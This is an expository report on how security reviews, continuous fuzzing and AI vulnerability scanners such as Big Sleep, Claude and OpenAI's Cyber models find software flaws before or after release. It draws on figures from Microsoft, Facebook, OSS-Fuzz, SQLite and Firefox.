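On January 15, 2002, after the Code Red and Nimda worms had attacked Microsoft's software, Bill Gates sent all employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". In the memo, which The Register published in full, he told them to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. That was the opposite of the "ship it on Tuesday" policy that Anderson had called rational a year earlier. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, 7,000 Microsoft programmers stopped development that February for security training. Product teams then held "security pushes", in which everyone reviewed code, ran tools and tests, and changed risky default settings. In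 the talk *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner (2010), one of the Microsoft managers responsible, says the pushes brought quick improvements but were immature and ad hoc.

In 2004 Microsoft replaced them with a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). It became mandatory for software that handles personal data, runs in organisations or connects to a network. Products such as stand-alone games for very young children were exempt.

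### What each step catches

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps. The last column applies them to the photo viewer and its website.

| Step | What happens | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling, during design | The team lists what needs protecting, how outsiders could reach it and what would stop them | A plan for private albums with no rule about who may open them |
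| Coding standards | Developers use safer replacements for risky operations | The unchecked copying of captions, before anyone writes it |
| Static analysis | A tool checks the source code without running it | The missing length check, if the tool has a rule for that mistake |
| Fuzzing | A tool feeds the program malformed files | The same mistake, if one of the files has an over-long caption |
| Code review | Trained developers read the source | Mistakes that the tools have no rule for |
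| Security push, during beta testing | The team reviews and tests the finished version, including old code it hasn't changed | An eight-year-old flaw carried over from an earlier version |
| Final Security Review | A separate team judges whether the product is ready | A pattern of missing checks, which sends the developers back to an earlier step |

Microsoft's central security team thought threat modelling was the most valuable step, partly because it stops developers from creating some flaws. The team rated penetration testing, in which testers attack the finished program, much lower as a way to find bugs. If such testing found many flaws just before release, the earlier steps had failed. The team also considered it infeasible for the final review to find every remaining flaw.

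### Fewer reported flaws, mostly by Microsoft's own count

Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was too early for conclusive claims about the SDL, but they found the early figures encouraging. Microsoft supplied the figures below, except for the SQL Server 2005 count, which is by the security researcher David Litchfield, and the Office test, which outsiders ran. A bulletin is Microsoft's announcement of a fix and can cover several flaws.

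| What the count covers | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003: critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 |
| The same products: vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years | 84 | 49 |
| Windows XP and Vista: known vulnerabilities in the first year, fixed or not | 119 to 129 | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000: bulletins in the 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
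| SQL Server 2005: flaws announced in the first year | No matching count | 0 |
| Office 2003 and Office 2010: flaws found by outside fuzzing | 126 exploitable | 7 potentially exploitable |

Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft, counted 36 fixed and 30 unfixed vulnerabilities in Vista after a year. Reports of his work agree on those numbers but not on XP's. ITBusiness.ca gives 65 fixed and 54 unfixed, Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* gives 68 and 54, and Computerworld gives a total of 129. On any of these figures, Vista had just over half as many vulnerabilities in total as XP.

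Jones compared the two systems at the same age, so Vista's newness doesn't explain the gap, but attackers' lack of interest might. A sceptic quoted by SC Magazine knew of no businesses running Vista and saw no reason for anyone to write malware for it. The Gartner analyst John Pescatore also told Computerworld that companies were slow to switch, though he still considered Vista a major improvement. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because a Microsoft engineer pointed out that outsiders who find a flaw affecting only older versions may not bother to report it, which makes those versions look better than they are.

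Vista also had new defences. User Account Control made it easier to work without administrator rights, and Protected Mode confined the browser. Wilson, who worked at Microsoft, reports that Vista had 60% fewer malware infections than an updated version of XP in the first half of 2007. Because the new defences limit the harm a flaw can do without removing it, they could account for much of that difference, but they are a weaker explanation for the lower number of flaws.

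Windows Server 2003's early total was 78% below its predecessor's, but over two and a half years the gap was 42%. The figures may differ partly because one counts serious bulletins and the other counts all vulnerabilities. Microsoft had also switched off more features by default in the new version, which can make a flaw less serious without removing it. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that the company had to re-rate old Windows 2000 bulletins for the comparison because that version predated the "important" rating.

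### SQL Server before and after

The database program SQL Server gives better evidence, because an outsider counted its flaws and they can be compared with a competitor's. Litchfield (2006), in *Which database is more secure?*, counted only flaws that outside researchers had reported and the vendor had fixed, many of which he had found himself. The list has 58 flaws in SQL Server 7 and 2000 from December 2000 to September 2003, and no specific flaw after that. SQL Server 2005, one of the first products to go through the whole SDL, had none in its first year.

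Litchfield gave the SDL most of the credit and said that good researchers were still examining SQL Server. The figures for Oracle's database partly support this. For 2005 and 2006, Litchfield lists no specific flaws for SQL Server and 154 for Oracle. Researchers clearly hadn't lost interest in databases, although some may have moved to Oracle because it was easier to break.

SQL Server 2000 was already in use when its team held a security push and released the results in Service Pack 3. The drop from 13 bulletins to 3 suggests that a thorough search can help old code as well as new. But the service pack came out in January 2003, and 42 of Litchfield's 58 flaws date from 2002. Microsoft was therefore comparing the new period with an exceptionally bad one, and the number of bulletins might well have fallen anyway.

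No flaws were reported in SQL Server 2005 until July 2008, nearly three years after its release, according to SQLServerCentral. Microsoft then fixed four flaws in a single update, which also applied to SQL Server 7.0 and 2000 (Microsoft, 2008). At least some of the flaws were therefore probably in code inherited from earlier versions, and Microsoft's reviewers had missed them despite following the full SDL.

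The Office comparison avoids the problem of attackers' changing interest, because the outsiders tested both versions. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* reports that the number of flaws found fell from 126 to 7. But Microsoft's developers had also been fuzzing their own products, so they had probably removed exactly the kind of flaw that the outsiders' fuzzing could find, as in the "same tool, same flaws" row in the example of a release with 100 flaws. Someone reading the code might have found a smaller improvement.

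### Warnings during review and warnings afterwards

When Facebook introduced Infer, a static analysis tool for its mobile apps and some of its server software, it learned how much the timing of a warning affects whether developers fix the flaw. At first, Infer checked the whole Android codebase every night and listed the problems it found. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 of them and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed fewer than 20% of Infer's warnings were false.

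The team then ran Infer on each change during code review, so its warnings appeared among the human reviewers' comments. Developers fixed over 70% of these warnings, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons why warnings are easier to act on during code review. A developer who gets a warning about old code has to stop other work and remember how that code functions, but during review the code is still fresh in their mind. The right person is also much easier to find, because a new change has an author waiting for approval, while whoever wrote the old code may have moved to another project or left the company. Infer aimed to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, because a warning that took an hour or more might arrive after the review discussion had ended.

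This wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly list covered problems anywhere in the code, including old ones that might never have caused trouble, while the warnings during review covered only new problems, so developers may have been reacting to the age of the code as well as the timing of the warnings. Many of Infer's warnings were also about crashes rather than security.

Facebook's other tool, Zoncolan, looked for security and privacy flaws in the more than 100 million lines of code behind the company's website. It traced data from untrusted sources, such as a web form, to places where that data could do damage. In six months, Facebook prevented 211 severe flaws by running Zoncolan on changes under review and found another 122 by running it on the whole codebase. Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security flaws Facebook found, more than either manual security reviews or reports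 from outsiders.

The 122 flaws show that a list of problems in old code can be useful if it goes to people whose job includes reading it. Security engineers read Zoncolan's list, then gave the product teams specific tasks with advice on the fix. Infer's nightly list had gone to developers who were busy with other work.

### How much human reviewers miss

People can spot flaws that a tool has no rule for, but they are unreliable. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Individual developers found between zero and five of them. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report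 possible flaws.

These developers knew they were looking for security flaws, which reviewers of ordinary changes may not have in mind. In another experiment, many developers who had overlooked a common vulnerability during a review could find it once the researchers warned them it was there, so they had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. An owner can tell an AI scanner to look for security flaws in every change, and other work won't cut its review short.

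### What this predicts for AI scanning

Microsoft's record makes it plausible that a serious search before release can cut the number of flaws outsiders find by about half, and sometimes more. It doesn't show that a scan alone would do this, because the SDL also changed how Microsoft designed software, trained its staff and chose default settings. A scan of finished source code comes after the design decisions that Microsoft's team considered most important. Large vendors have also been doing much of this for years, so AI will probably add less for them than the SDL did for Microsoft. The biggest improvements may come in ordinary software whose owners could never have stopped work for a month to review it.

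Facebook's experience suggests that owners should put AI findings into code review where they can. In the release with 100 flaws, a 70% fix rate would leave attackers about 13 to find, and a fix rate near zero would leave them nearly all of their original 30. AI scanners may do better than Infer because they can often prove that a flaw is real. But an agent that needs hours to prove a flaw might not finish before the review ends. Owners may need a quick check of each change and a slower search of the whole program, with security staff to handle the results.

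Microsoft's final review began two to six months before the software was complete, and developers were supposed to make few other changes after it started. Firefox code now reaches users in about 19 to 33 days. By 2010, Microsoft had adapted the SDL to faster projects by scheduling the most critical checks in every short development cycle and the rest less often. With AI, more of the process could fit into each cycle, if developers can also make the fixes in that time.

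The older tools also depended on people knowing what to look for. Facebook's engineers usually added a rule to Zoncolan after somebody found an example of the flaw. They counted about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but missed, but that count excludes every type of flaw it had no rule for. A language model can look for mistakes that nobody has written a rule for, so the limits of static analysis are a poor guide to what AI will miss.

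The comparison is also too favourable to AI because attackers are better equipped now. Outsiders who looked for flaws in Vista generally had neither its source code nor Microsoft's internal analysis tools. Attackers today can often use the same AI models as the software's owner, and sometimes have the source code too. Even if an AI scan removed as many flaws as the SDL did, attackers might therefore still find more flaws than Microsoft's figures suggest.

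## Continuous fuzzing and AI-written fuzz harnesses

Microsoft used fuzzing as one of several steps before a release. Many open-source projects now fuzz their newest code every day, which gives them a chance to find a mistake before it reaches most users. Google's OSS-Fuzz, the most popular such service, eventually publishes its bug reports, so researchers can study how quickly it finds bugs and how quickly developers fix them.

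### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they track which parts of the program each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure, which would work like this for the photo viewer:

1. The developers supply a few ordinary photos.
2. The fuzzer picks one and makes a small random change, such as flipping a bit.
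3. It runs the viewer on the altered photo and records which code ran.
4. If the viewer crashes, the fuzzer reports the crash and saves the photo.
5. If the viewer doesn't crash but the photo reaches code that no earlier photo reached, the fuzzer adds it to its collection, called the corpus.
6. It picks another photo from the corpus and repeats the process until time runs out.

Suppose none of the original photos has a caption. A random change might eventually switch on a photo's caption marker, and the fuzzer would keep the changed photo because it reaches the caption code for the first time. A later change might raise the caption's length from 20 to 5,000, and AddressSanitizer would halt the program. Without the record of coverage, the fuzzer would have to make both changes at once by luck.

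Developers also have to write a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs into one part of the code. The viewer's harness would pass each photo to the code that reads photos, without opening a window. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives the example of libpng, an image library whose harness loads and processes PNG files.

### A daily test of the newest code

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, and by August 2025 it covered 1,320 projects (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, *Raise or Check?*, 2026). By default, it rebuilds each project once a day and fuzzes the new version.

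When a photo crashes the viewer, OSS-Fuzz trims the file to the smallest one that still causes the crash. It then looks for the commit responsible by starting with an older version of the viewer that opens the photo safely and a newer one that crashes, testing a version halfway between them, and repeatedly halving the gap. With 64 commits to search, this takes about six tests. OSS-Fuzz sends the developers a private report and publishes it 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

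Continuous fuzzing suits regressions because by the time a developer adds a feature such as captions, the corpus already reaches much of the older code, which gives the fuzzer a good starting point for exploring the change. In *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues tested fuzzers on ten real regressions from OSS-Fuzz, and existing inputs triggered three of them without further fuzzing. A Mozilla developer interviewed for *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) called fuzzing very effective for regressions because it is easy to automate once it is in place.

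In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Zhu and Böhme found that 77% of 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs were regressions. The share rose as fuzzing continued, from 20% of projects' first reported bugs to 92% after a few hundred reports. New projects typically produced two or three reports a day at first, mostly about old bugs, and then settled at three or four a week as developers introduced new bugs.

Zhu and Böhme therefore built a fuzzer that prioritises code that has changed recently or often. Kato and colleagues report that SyzRisk, a similar tool for the Linux kernel, improved the time taken to expose bugs by 61% over the fuzzer it was compared with. But Wolff and colleagues saw no clear advantage for such specialised fuzzers on the ten regressions they tested, and several of the tools didn't work with every program.

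### Five days or 324

Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz typically detects a bug within days. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), Keller, Meyers and Meneely found that bugs typically survive for most of a year. The studies differ mainly in when they start counting a bug's age.

| | Ding and Le Goues | Keller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reports collected | 23,907 from 316 projects | 44,102 from 562 projects |
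| Start of the clock | The end of the range of commits in which OSS-Fuzz found that the crash began | The commit that probably wrote the faulty code, traced back from the fix |
| Median time to detection | 5 days | Not given |
| Median time from detection to fix | 5.3 days | 2 days |
| Median time from mistake to fix | Not given | 324 days |

The faulty code can be much older than the crash. One method might date the FFmpeg flaw to the original mistake in 2003, and the other to the reorganisation in 2010. Of the bugs that Keller and colleagues traced, 47% were introduced before the project started using OSS-Fuzz, so its daily tests could not have caught them when they were new.

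Both methods have weaknesses. Ding and Le Goues used the latest possible date for the start of the crash, which makes detection look a little faster than it was. Keller and colleagues could trace only about 8,000 bugs, and their method can identify the wrong commit if a fix merely works around the problem. Still, slow detection also occurs outside their sample. Abreu, Ravanbakhsh and Viswanathan say in *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs* (2021) that fuzzing at Google often reports bugs long after developers introduced them.

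### Ten minutes per commit

A project can catch mistakes even earlier by fuzzing each commit before accepting it. Developers don't like to wait, so these runs are short. CIFuzz, the OSS-Fuzz tool for this purpose, typically runs for ten minutes.

Klooster, Turkmen and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and Scalability of Fuzzing Techniques in CI/CD Pipelines*, put known bugs back into nine software libraries and fuzzed them for between five minutes and eight hours. Fifteen-minute runs found at least one bug in about half the libraries. Longer runs found more in five of the nine, so they recommend short runs on each commit and an occasional eight-hour run overnight. In the seven libraries where they could measure it, 55% of compiled harnesses were identical before and after a commit and didn't need another run.

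Wolff and colleagues' test was closer to daily development, because each program contained one real regression. Between them, the fuzzers found five of the ten regressions within five minutes and six within an hour, but none found the other four. The starting corpus mattered a great deal. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, found a flaw in the networking program Open vSwitch in every one-hour trial when it started from a corpus built up over two weeks, but in only 35% of trials when it started from the project's own test files.

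Extra fuzzing finds more vulnerabilities but takes a lot of computing time. Kato and colleagues simulated extra fuzzing on days when a statistical model predicted that developers had introduced a vulnerability. The strategy that needed the least computing time found 121 of 968 vulnerabilities and used about 92 extra sessions for each one it found, where one session is a normal day's fuzzing for that project. The strategy that found the most, 278, used about 680 sessions for each. Much of this effort was wasted because developers had introduced a known vulnerability on only about 6% of the days the model flagged.

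### How many bugs this catches before release

These studies allow a rough estimate. Suppose OSS-Fuzz eventually reports 100 bugs in a project with Firefox's pre-release window of about 19 to 33 days. About 77 would be regressions, and OSS-Fuzz would report half of those, or about 38, within five days. Developers had fixed 78% of the reported bugs in Ding and Le Goues's sample, and Keller and colleagues found that about three-quarters of fixes came within a week. At those rates, developers would fix about 22 of the 38 bugs within 12 days after they were introduced, well before release.

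The real number should be higher, because some bugs that take a little longer to find or patch would still be fixed in time. But it is probably below 50, since half the bugs that Keller and colleagues traced survived at least 324 days. Fuzzing might therefore catch between a fifth and a half of these bugs before release.

This range combines different samples and ways of dating bugs, and it assumes that developers fix bugs no faster when they are detected quickly. It also covers all kinds of bugs, but OSS-Fuzz classed only 21% of those in Keller and colleagues' study as security-related. In 15 projects with long records of vulnerabilities, Kato and colleagues found that OSS-Fuzz detected 16.1% of the vulnerabilities on the day they were introduced. That figure is consistent with the range but doesn't narrow it much.

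Detection times may have a long tail, although Ding and Le Goues describe them as exponentially distributed. An exponential distribution with a median of five days would put over 90% of detections within 19 days, but that estimate may be too optimistic. They describe fixing times the same way, and those clearly don't fit. About 10% of fixes came after 90 days, whereas an exponential distribution with a median of 5.3 days would leave almost none that late.

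The 100 bugs in this estimate also include only those that fuzzing eventually finds. The bugs caught would be a smaller share of all exploitable flaws in new code, well short of the 80 out of 100 that the owner removed in the earlier example.

### Asking a model to write the harness

Writing good harnesses is tedious, so projects often leave code untested. Language models can take over much of this work. For the photo viewer, suppose the existing harness tests photos but nothing tests the files that store albums:

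1. A coverage report shows that the fuzzer never reaches the album code, so the system picks the function that reads album files.
2. The model reads the function and related definitions, then writes a harness that passes the fuzzer's data to it.
3. The system compiles the harness.
4. If compilation fails, the model reads the error messages and tries again.
5. The fuzzer runs the harness for a while, and the system checks whether it reaches the album code.
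6. The model or a developer sorts the crashes into flaws in the viewer and mistakes in the harness.

The last step matters because a harness can use a function in ways the real program never does. If the viewer always creates an empty album before reading a file into it, but the harness doesn't, the function may crash even though no album file could harm a user. A developer who receives many reports of such crashes may start to ignore the reports.

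*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) notes that OSS-Fuzz has adopted harnesses written by language models. Google's system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, gives the model information about the source code and uses fixed rules to decide what else to show it when a harness needs repair. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) examines it alongside Sherpa, which has an AI coding agent write, compile and repair the harnesses. Sherpa also looks for functions that handle data an attacker could control, which is a better guide to security than coverage alone.

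The quality of a generated harness is hard to test. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) took 100 existing harnesses from 39 projects, hid each one while a model wrote a replacement, and compared how much code the two reached. This is a sensible test of whether a model can do work that people have already done, but it may overstate how well the model would do on code that nobody has written a harness for. The chosen harnesses had stable coverage, so their functions were known to be practical to fuzz. The originals were also public, so the model may have seen them in training.

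Even a good new harness may not help much with new code at first. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 878 projects. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of them in the first session. That share had fallen below 5% by the 26th session, and it then settled at around 2%. A harness for previously untested code would probably follow the same pattern, finding latent bugs first and mostly regressions later.

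### What the fuzzer never reaches

Projects also need new harnesses as they grow. Shirai and colleagues describe Mbed TLS, an encryption library whose code kept growing while the amount that fuzzing reached stayed nearly constant, so the share of tested code fell even though OSS-Fuzz kept running. They also cite research that traced 61.7% of the obstacles that stop fuzzers reaching more code to harness design. AI could help a good deal if owners ask it for a harness whenever they add a feature.

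More harnesses won't help with flaws that don't crash the program. Keller and colleagues compared the types of bug that OSS-Fuzz reported with the types of vulnerability published for the same projects. OSS-Fuzz reported memory errors, but nothing the researchers could match to failures of authorisation, authentication or encryption. OSS-Fuzz would also miss the exposed private album, unless somebody wrote a harness that checks who can open it.

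Many of the crashes that fuzzing finds are of little use to attackers. Ding and Le Goues judged that 52% of the bugs mainly made programs stop working or run out of resources, and only 2% were the kind of memory overwrite that the caption code allows. A fuzzer can also miss a serious memory error in code it tests regularly, as with the SQLite flaw that Google's Big Sleep agent found.

Attackers can also fuzz open-source code, using the project's own harnesses and their own computers. OSS-Fuzz publishes coverage reports, so they can see which code it hasn't reached and ask a model to write harnesses for that code. They can also use bugs that have already been published. In Ding and Le Goues's sample, 22% of the published bugs had no verified fix, and those had been open for a median of 437 days. Many were hard to reproduce or fairly harmless, but an attacker could look through them for the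 exceptions.

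## AI audits of development code at large vendors and open-source projects

Since 2024, AI companies and software owners have reported hundreds of vulnerabilities that fuzzing and human review had missed. Most were in software already in use. These finds show how well AI can spot flaws, but an owner gets the full head start only when a scan catches a flaw before the code ships, and few published results involve unreleased code.

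### A flaw that never reached a SQLite release

The best-documented case is a memory error that Google's Big Sleep agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found in SQLite's development code in early October 2024. Google Project Zero reported it to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release.

The agent wasn't checking each new commit for mistakes. It was doing variant analysis, which starts from a known bug and looks for similar ones elsewhere in the program. Attackers already did this by hand, and the Big Sleep team thought it suited language models better than an open-ended search because it gave them a concrete place to start. The search went roughly like this:

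1. The team collected recent SQLite commits and removed trivial changes and edits to documentation.
2. It gave the agent a commit's description and the lines that had changed, and asked for related problems that might remain in the current code.
3. The agent read the surrounding code and suspected that SQLite mishandled certain search conditions.
4. It adapted a test that came with the commit, but the test needed an add-on that its copy of SQLite didn't have.
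5. It searched the source for a built-in feature that could do the same job and wrote a new test around it.
6. The test crashed SQLite, though because of a slightly different bug from the one the agent was trying to trigger. The agent then worked out the cause and wrote a report.

SQLite identifies columns by number and uses -1 as a marker for a row's identifier. One function treated the marker as an ordinary column number, so it wrote to memory just before the space reserved for its results. A check in the agent's test version stopped the program at this point. Ordinary versions omit such checks, so the error would probably have been exploitable in them.

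Regular fuzzing had missed the flaw because the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the feature that contained it, and another harness used an older copy of the function, from before the mistake was introduced. The team then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a program that contained the flaw for 150 CPU-hours (about six days on one processor core), and it still found nothing. AFL is poorly suited to database queries because most random changes to a query produce nonsense that SQLite rejects at once. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the fuzzing SQLite actually had than about the best fuzzing it could have had.

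Google found this flaw from outside the SQLite project, using public code, so an attacker with a similar agent could have found it that week. Users were safe because Google caught the flaw early and SQLite's developers acted within a day. The case therefore supports the claim that defenders can act earlier than attackers, but it doesn't test the advantage of having private source code.

Big Sleep found its 2025 SQLite flaw at a much later stage, after release. The flaw, listed in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-6965, affected versions before 3.50.2. Google said its threat analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and that Big Sleep helped locate it. SQLite's developers could fix the code quickly, but every program that contained an older copy still needed an update.

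### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

Mozilla has published the fullest account of a large AI audit. The audit began in February 2026, when researchers at Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs that websites send to the browser. The model reported a memory error after twenty minutes. A researcher confirmed it in the latest Firefox release, so the flawed code was already on users' computers.

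While Anthropic was checking and reporting that first bug, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla told the researchers to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might not matter for security. After two weeks, the researchers had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports.

Twenty-two of the 112 bugs were security-sensitive. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity and fixed all 22 in Firefox 148. The other 90 included many cases where Firefox stopped because an internal check failed. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says fuzzers often find such bugs too, but that the model also found types of logic error that fuzzers had not.

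Mozilla then ran its own searches, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 low.

In 2025, Mozilla had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month. That rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April, more than a year's worth at the earlier rate. The April fixes came from these sources:

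| How the flaw was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The three approximate figures are equal because Mozilla said only that the remaining 111 bugs found internally split roughly into thirds. On these numbers, Mozilla's AI system accounted for about four-fifths of the fixes. Fuzzing and other internal methods produced at least as many fixes as Mozilla shipped from all sources in a typical month of 2025, so AI added to the older methods without replacing them.

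### How Mozilla turned reports into fixes

Mozilla built its search system on top of the machinery it already used for fuzzing. At first, engineers watched the model work and adjusted its instructions as it went. Once it was working well, they ran many searches at the same time:

1. Engineers choose files or functions to search, using their own judgement and automatic signals.
2. The system tells each copy of the model that its target contains a bug. The copy then tests its suspicions and drops those it can't reproduce, much as in Anthropic's scaffold.
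3. The system compares the remaining reports with known bugs to remove duplicates.
4. Engineers judge how serious each bug is, write and review a fix, test it and ship it.

This system can switch to a better model with little extra work. Mozilla says each model upgrade improved the search, the test cases and the explanations.

Mozilla usually decides whether a bug is high severity by looking at the type of crash, such as an AddressSanitizer report of access to the wrong memory, without building an exploit. This saves time and makes engineers less likely to dismiss a dangerous flaw as harmless. But many of the 180 high-severity flaws would do little to help an attacker take over a computer without a second flaw to escape the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website.

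Mozilla also searched for that second kind of flaw. It let the model alter Firefox's code to act as if an attacker had already taken over a website's process, as long as the altered code ran only inside the sandbox. The model could then look for ways to escape the sandbox without first finding a way to take over the process. Fuzzers have particular trouble finding flaws in this part of the browser.

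The search found more than crashes. In one published report, the model found that a hijacked website process could send any wallpaper image to Firefox's most privileged process, which would then decode it. This would cause harm only if the image decoder also had a flaw. Finding the problem required recognizing that the privileged process trusted an image it shouldn't, a kind of reasoning Mozilla considers hard to automate. This is a single example, but it suggests that AI can find some design mistakes that a simple crash test would miss.

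The logs also show the model repeatedly trying and failing to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects get their behaviour. Researchers had previously escaped this way, and Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the privileged process, which blocked the whole approach instead of fixing one bug at a time. For a code owner, one such change can be worth more than many individual fixes because it also protects against flaws that no scan has found.

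Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. The work continued after the spring, and by November security fixes took up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, compared with about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is still fairly optimistic that AI is helping engineers fix flaws before attackers can use them. If Holley is right that the defects are finite, and Mozilla is clearing a backlog, that share should eventually fall, but it is too early to tell.

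### Most of these flaws had probably shipped

Mozilla described its AI programme as a search for latent vulnerabilities, and the twelve bugs it detailed publicly fit that description. One was a 15-year-old flaw in the code for labelling groups of form fields, and another was a 20-year-old flaw in XSLT, a language for transforming documents. A third, which involved tables with more than 65,535 rows, had escaped fuzzers for years even though a very small test could trigger it.

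Mozilla chose these examples to cover different parts of the browser and said the choice was somewhat arbitrary. It hasn't given the ages of all 271 flaws, so some may have been in unreleased code. But the Firefox figures are mainly evidence about fixing flaws in a browser that had already shipped, and they don't show that all 271 were caught before release.

They do have some bearing on what a scan before release could achieve, because each of these old mistakes was once new code that Mozilla's reviewers and tools let through. A model as good as Mythos Preview might have caught many of them then, but probably not all, because some flaws become dangerous only after later changes, as happened in FFmpeg. The 15-year-old Firefox flaw depended on unusual conditions in several distant parts of the browser, and they may not all have existed when the mistake was new.

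Fixing shipped flaws also carries a risk that mostly doesn't arise when an owner catches them before release. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that fixes appear in Firefox's public code before users receive them, and that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an openly available model to turn such fixes into attacks on six Firefox versions.

### From whole files to individual patches

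In the spring, Mozilla planned to add AI to its automatic tests to scan each patch as it entered the shared code. This would be much closer to the head start supporters have in mind. Mozilla expected patch scans to work at least as well as its scans of whole files, since models can handle many forms of context.

It is unclear whether Mozilla has begun the patch scans. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, say that Mozilla continues to use leading language models to find and fix security bugs, but they don't mention scanning individual patches. Google scans changes to Chrome before they enter the shared code, so the idea is practical for a large browser, but we can't infer from this how many flaws Mozilla would catch.

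Meanwhile, outsiders kept finding flaws in Firefox. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for vulnerability research, found 81 previously unreported ones. Mozilla rated all of them high severity and has shipped fixes for many (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that the model also found that 30 known bugs were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI gave Mozilla tests that reproduced the problems, along with proposed fixes.

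That is a lot of serious flaws to find in a browser that Mozilla had just searched so extensively. Mozilla may have missed some of them, since its scans covered selected areas and it said in the spring that it hadn't found all of Firefox's latent bugs. GPT-6 Cyber may also find flaws that Claude misses, and some flaws may be in code that developers have added since April. Without knowing the age of each flaw, it's impossible to say how much each of these factors contributed.

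Firefox 159 followed on October 27 with 167 security fixes, according to News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026). The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's AI with finding all 167 flaws. That is probably an overstatement, since OpenAI's campaign found 81 new flaws and Mozilla was also running its own searches.

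### Chrome, Microsoft and OpenAI's commit scanner

Other large vendors publish less detail. Google uses its Gemini models to find, sort and fix Chrome vulnerabilities, and 何 reports that Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws in June 2026. That total doesn't show how many were in versions people were using, though Google could probably count them from Chromium's release-channel labels.

Google's searches also leave flaws for others to find. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described two in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In one, V8 wrongly skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory. The other could let an attacker get past a barrier that V8 uses to contain such errors. OpenAI found both with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, and reported them to Google. It didn't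 say when the flaws entered the code, so they may predate Google's AI scanning, or the scanning may have missed them.

OpenAI reported much larger numbers for operating systems. In August it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities that could give an attacker extra privileges in a popular kernel, the core of an operating system. It also reported three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system. In November, according to InternetUA, OpenAI gave Linux developers 304 critical results from GPT-6 Cyber, with suggested fixes. Like Google in the SQLite case, OpenAI was searching someone else's code, and the owners still had to check the results and make the repairs.

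OpenAI tries to reduce that burden through a scheme with the security company Trail of Bits. Many maintainers already have more reports than they can easily handle, so security engineers review the AI's findings and help to patch them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). This may help owners who lack the staff that Mozilla had.

Microsoft's public numbers are even harder to interpret. Its September 2026 update addressed a record 973 CVEs, according to Help Net Security, but that count doesn't show how many AI or Microsoft's own staff found. It also excludes flaws Microsoft fixed before release, because monthly updates repair products that customers already have. In November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the flood of AI-found vulnerabilities could cause more outages if companies handled it badly.

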